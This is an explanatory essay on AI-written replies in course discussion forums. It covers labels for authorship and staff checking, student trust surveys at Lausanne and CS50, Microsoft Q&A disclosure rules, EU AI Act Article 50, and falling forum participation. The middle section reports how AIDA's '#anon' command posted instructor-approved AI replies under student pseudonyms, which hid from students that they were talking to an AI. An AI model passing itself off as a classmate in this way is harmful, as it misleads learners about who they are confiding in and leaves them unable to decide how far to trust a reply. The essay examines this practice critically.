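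An old error becomes harder to detect once a new reply has repeated it. A facilitator who checks the reply against last year's thread will find that they agree, but only because the reply was based on that thread. The campus tutor in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* avoids a similar problem within a conversation. It uses recent dialogue to interpret a follow-up question, but then retrieves course material again instead of treating its own earlier text as an authority.

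Each answer in a forum archive should be labelled with its date, whether a person or a model wrote it, and whether a facilitator checked it. The archive should remove answers about deadlines when the course ends. Staff who correct or delete a reply also have to make sure the search database is updated, because systems like AIDA store a processed copy of old posts there, and an error deleted from the forum can remain in that copy.

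## Labels, learner trust and the number of people left to check

Labels showing who wrote an answer and who checked it are useful in live threads as well as in the archive, because learners use them to decide whether to check a reply themselves. A learner who checks may catch an error for the whole class, but AI replies can leave fewer people on the forum to check answers.

### What a label can tell learners

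An AI reply may have separate labels for who wrote it, whether staff checked it and whether the asker accepted it. Learners can easily read too much into each one:

| Label | What it means | What learners may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | A model produced the text | The course vouches for whatever its own AI posts |
| Checked by staff | A facilitator approved the reply | The facilitator wrote it, or tested every line |
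| Accepted by the asker | The asker was satisfied | Staff agree that it is correct |

If the learner who asked for a hint about her vowel-counting program accepts the full solution she got instead, her classmates will see an AI label and a check mark on the reply. Some may think that the instructor approved the code and that they are free to copy it into a graded exercise, even if no staff member has opened the thread.

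If a forum labels only the replies from its own AI, learners may assume that people wrote everything else, including an answer that a classmate pasted from ChatGPT.

A better staff label would describe the check, for example "Written by AI. A teaching assistant ran this code on 12 October." Learners would then know that the code runs, but wouldn't assume that anyone had checked the explanation. If someone edits the reply, the forum should remove the staff label until a facilitator has checked it again.

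### How much students in Lausanne trusted the replies

Barghorn and colleagues surveyed students in the Lausanne calculus course, where the forum labelled AI replies. Of the 610 students, 186 completed the survey, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 105 who had asked at least one question about course content on the forum.

Thirty-nine percent of the students (about 41) trusted the replies enough to use them without always checking, 31.5 percent (about 33) did not, and the rest were neutral. The difference between the first two groups is small enough to be chance. The first group could also include students who check difficult replies but not easy ones. Because the students knew that the instructor would review the replies, some of their trust may have been in the instructor.

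Students liked getting a fast answer that an instructor later checked. About 70 percent said that immediate answers saved them time, and 80 percent wanted a similar system in other courses. About 16 of the 54 students who wrote comments said they appreciated a quick answer followed by the instructor's confirmation. These comments responded to open questions, so more students might have agreed if the survey had asked about this directly.

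The students also rated the replies' teaching fit much higher than the instructors did. Eighty-one percent of students said the replies matched the intent of their questions well or perfectly, while the instructors who graded the 150 test replies found a full match in only 44.7 percent. The two groups used different scales and judged different replies, and the researchers adjusted the system during the semester. But students may also find it hard to tell when a shorter hint would have taught them more.

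One student found it reassuring that the model relied entirely on the course website, and wrote that "it never produces answers out of nowhere". Training on course material gave the replies familiar notation and examples, but the instructors judged about 13 percent of the test replies incorrect. A label such as "trained on this course" could therefore make learners too trusting.

All these figures are self-reported. Barghorn and colleagues warn that students may overstate how consistently they check replies, even in an anonymous survey. If so, more than 39 percent may sometimes use a reply unchecked. The analysis also excludes students who only read the forum, who were probably the larger group, since only 154 students had posted questions by late November. A course could measure behaviour more directly by counting how many homework solutions repeat a mistake from an AI reply that the instructor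 later deleted.

Students in Harvard's CS50 also trusted their course's AI, despite a warning. Liu and colleagues report that the course advised students to think critically and not assume that AI messages were always correct. In a mid-semester survey in autumn 2023, 69 percent were very or generally confident in the accuracy of the AI tools, and only 4 percent were not confident. The survey was not anonymous, and it also covered the private chat. We can't tell whether the warning had any effect, because there was no comparison group that didn't see it.

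### AI replies posted as an anonymous student

AIDA's `#anon` command published a reply under a student pseudonym. According to figures from Qiao and colleagues, the Auckland instructor used it in half of all requests to AIDA and in about three-quarters of those that asked for a draft. The instructor discarded some drafts, so the share of published replies that used the command may differ.

Ed gives each anonymous poster a name such as "Anonymous Kangaroo", which stays the same throughout a thread. Other students therefore could not tell AIDA's replies from a classmate's.

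Qiao and colleagues hoped the disguise would let students explore ideas more freely with someone who seemed to be a peer, and they cite research on how students learn from each other. They also wanted to avoid a common complaint that bots lack human intelligence and emotion. When the instructor answered the Git setup question in disguise, the aim was to suggest that a helpful classmate had replied and so encourage students to support each other.

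The university's ethics committee approved the arrangement. Students received a general notice that the forum included an AI module, but were not told which posts came from it. They could withdraw from the research by deleting their posts. Students deleted 24 of the 277 posts, though not necessarily to withdraw.

The instructor also chose and approved every reply, so students weren't dealing with an unsupervised bot. But the general notice is a weak basis for consent. Students who knew the forum used AI still couldn't tell when they were talking to it, so they couldn't decide whether they wanted to. Deleting a post kept it out of the research data but didn't help a student avoid disguised AI replies in other threads.

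The disguise is harder to defend when students start a conversation with the supposed classmate. Some students at Auckland did, and the instructor sometimes wrote the next answer, so a student could admit a misunderstanding to a "peer" who was really the instructor. If students found out, they might also stop trusting real classmates who post anonymously.

Qiao and colleagues did not measure whether the disguise made students participate more, and they leave measuring engagement to future work. The trial of BoilerTAI at Purdue doesn't settle the question either, because its students believed a person had written the answers.

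Hiding the source also affects how readers check a reply. They might be quicker to correct a classmate than an instructor, which would help if the reply were wrong. But they don't know that the instructor approved it, so they may ignore a sound answer or waste time checking it. The label "Drafted by AI, approved by your instructor" would be honest and more informative.

### Microsoft's rules for members

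On 9 January 2026, Microsoft announced that it had expanded its policies on AI-generated content. Microsoft Q&A members who use AI to write answers must name the tool and state in the answer that they validated or updated its output.

A moderator may post a comment about the policy before deleting an answer that breaks it, and Microsoft may suspend repeat offenders, who can appeal. But moderators first have to recognise undisclosed AI text, and readers have only a member's word that they checked the answer. A course that adopts the policy could also ask members to describe what they checked.

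### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets disclosure rules for some uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It postponed rules for high-risk systems, but most of Article 50 still took effect on 2 August 2026. The main change to Article 50 concerns hidden marks that let software recognise AI-generated content, including text. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, according to law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on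 AI enters into force today* (2026). Both dates have now passed. These marks don't replace a visible label, since learners can't see them.

The most important rule for course forums is that people must know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The duty falls on the system's provider, usually the company that sells it. A university that develops its own system and runs it under its own name is also a provider. The European Commission lists educational chatbots as an example of such systems and counts a single question and reply as an interaction. An AI that posts replies by itself on an EU university's forum is therefore probably covered, even if staff may check the replies later.

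The rule probably doesn't apply if a facilitator properly reviews a draft and sends it, because the learner is then communicating with a person. That is less clear if an EU university copied AIDA's anonymous posting, since the apparent sender would be a student who doesn't exist. The Act's research exemption wouldn't apply, because it covers only systems used solely for research, and AIDA also answered real questions for a course.

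Where the duty applies, learners must get the information clearly and no later than their first interaction. A notice that is easy to overlook, such as one only in a manual or the terms of use, isn't enough, and a sentence in a long syllabus would probably fail too. The duty protects people who interact with the system, which may not include classmates who only read the thread, so the safest place for the label is on the reply itself.

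A separate rule requires organisations to disclose their use of AI to produce text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Posting in a forum open only to a course's students probably doesn't count as publication, since the Commission excludes closed private groups and an organisation's internal communications. This is less clear for a forum that anyone can join. Even there, a reply about a Python loop is unlikely to concern a matter of public interest, but one about vaccine safety in a public health course could.

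The rule doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission says human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance, including the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval doesn't count, and the exemption lapses if an AI makes substantive changes afterwards. Whoever holds editorial responsibility should make their identity and contact details easy to find. Most course forums won't need this exemption, but the Commission's definition of review would be a good minimum standard for a "checked by staff" label.

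These rules probably do not cover learners who paste chatbot answers into a forum. The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use of AI from this disclosure duty, and the Commission gives students who have AI write their homework as an example. A course that wants learners to disclose AI answers therefore needs its own rule, like the one Microsoft Q&A has.

### Fewer questions on the forum

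Labels can prompt learners to check a reply only if those learners still read the forum. In CS50, students asked an average of 0.89 questions each on Ed in autumn 2022 and 0.28 in autumn 2023, a drop of 69 percent. Liu and colleagues conjecture that many students had moved to private chats with the CS50 Duck.

ChatGPT may also have contributed. It came out on 30 November 2022, near the end of the first of these semesters, and some students may have used it despite the course's restrictions. The roughly 70 students in the summer 2023 course also had the AI tools, yet they asked an average of 1.1 questions each on Ed, more than in either autumn. A small summer course is hard to compare with a large autumn one, but this suggests that an AI tutor doesn't always reduce the number of questions on the forum.

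Forum posts also fell at Berkeley after a programming course introduced 61A Bot, a homework assistant that interacted with students more than 100,000 times. According to Qiao and colleagues, the bot's developers reported that instructors could see less of what students were struggling with.

In both cases, learners take their questions to private assistants, where classmates can't see the answers. By the end of 2023, CS50's AI tools were receiving 15,000 to 20,000 private prompts worldwide on a typical day. If an answer was wrong, the learner who received it was often the only person who could notice.

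### What the decline means for checking

If fewer questions also mean fewer regular readers, learners will report fewer errors. Suppose that each reader of a wrong reply has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reader does so is:

```
chance of a report = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^readers
```

With 15 readers, the chance is 54 percent. With only five, it falls to 23 percent.

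When learners post fewer questions on the forum, staff can check a larger share of the replies. In a hypothetical course with 1,000 students posting at CS50's rates, the number of forum questions falls from 890 to 280. If an AI answers every question and staff have time to read 300 replies, they can read about a third of them before the drop and all of them after it. If staff catch 80 percent of the errors in the replies they read, the share of all forum errors they catch would rise from 27 to 80 percent.

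But if the other 610 questions have moved to a private chat, the course as a whole is no better protected. Staff used to check 300 of the 890 answers and now check 280. Classmates could see the 590 answers that staff didn't have time to read, but they can't see any of the 610 private ones. A course that reports only the forum's error rate would miss this and seem to have improved.

The remaining questions may also be the harder ones that the private chat couldn't answer. If so, the AI is more likely to be wrong again when it replies on the forum, and staff will need longer to check each reply.

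### Whether AI replies discourage classmates

AI replies on the forum could also discourage classmates from answering. A learner who knows the answer may see that the AI has already replied and move on. The asker then loses a second opinion, and the classmate loses a chance to learn by explaining. The effect could last beyond one semester if the course recruits moderators from learners who often give good answers, because fewer learners would have had the practice.

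The evidence is mixed, and there is too little of it to estimate how many answers from classmates a course loses when an AI replies first. FaciHub's approved replies were followed by more sociable contributions from learners, although that course was built around discussion. *Asynchronous discussion forums in the age of AI tutors* cites evidence that instructors who reply publicly can increase interaction between students, which suggests that an early answer doesn't always end a conversation. The same review describes a study of elementary school book discussions in which an AI kept conversations going longer but teachers drew more out of the students. It also cites a 2026 survey by Yoshida and colleagues, which found that research on AI in forums was still immature and often relied on case studies.

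A course could test whether delaying AI replies leads more classmates to answer. It could post the AI reply immediately for a random half of new questions and two hours later for the rest, then compare how many classmates answer, how many errors they report and how long askers wait. Some learners would wait longer for help, so the course should exempt questions posted just before a deadline. If the delay brings in many more answers from classmates, it may be worth keeping on weekday afternoons, when other learners are around to reply.

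Courses can also bring some private answers back to the forum by adding a "share to forum" button to the private chat. A learner could use it to post a question and the AI's answer, with the learner's name hidden from classmates and the answer labelled as not yet checked by staff. If participation counts towards the grade, the course could give credit for finding an error in a shared answer and showing how to verify it, to give learners a reason to check answers that look finished.
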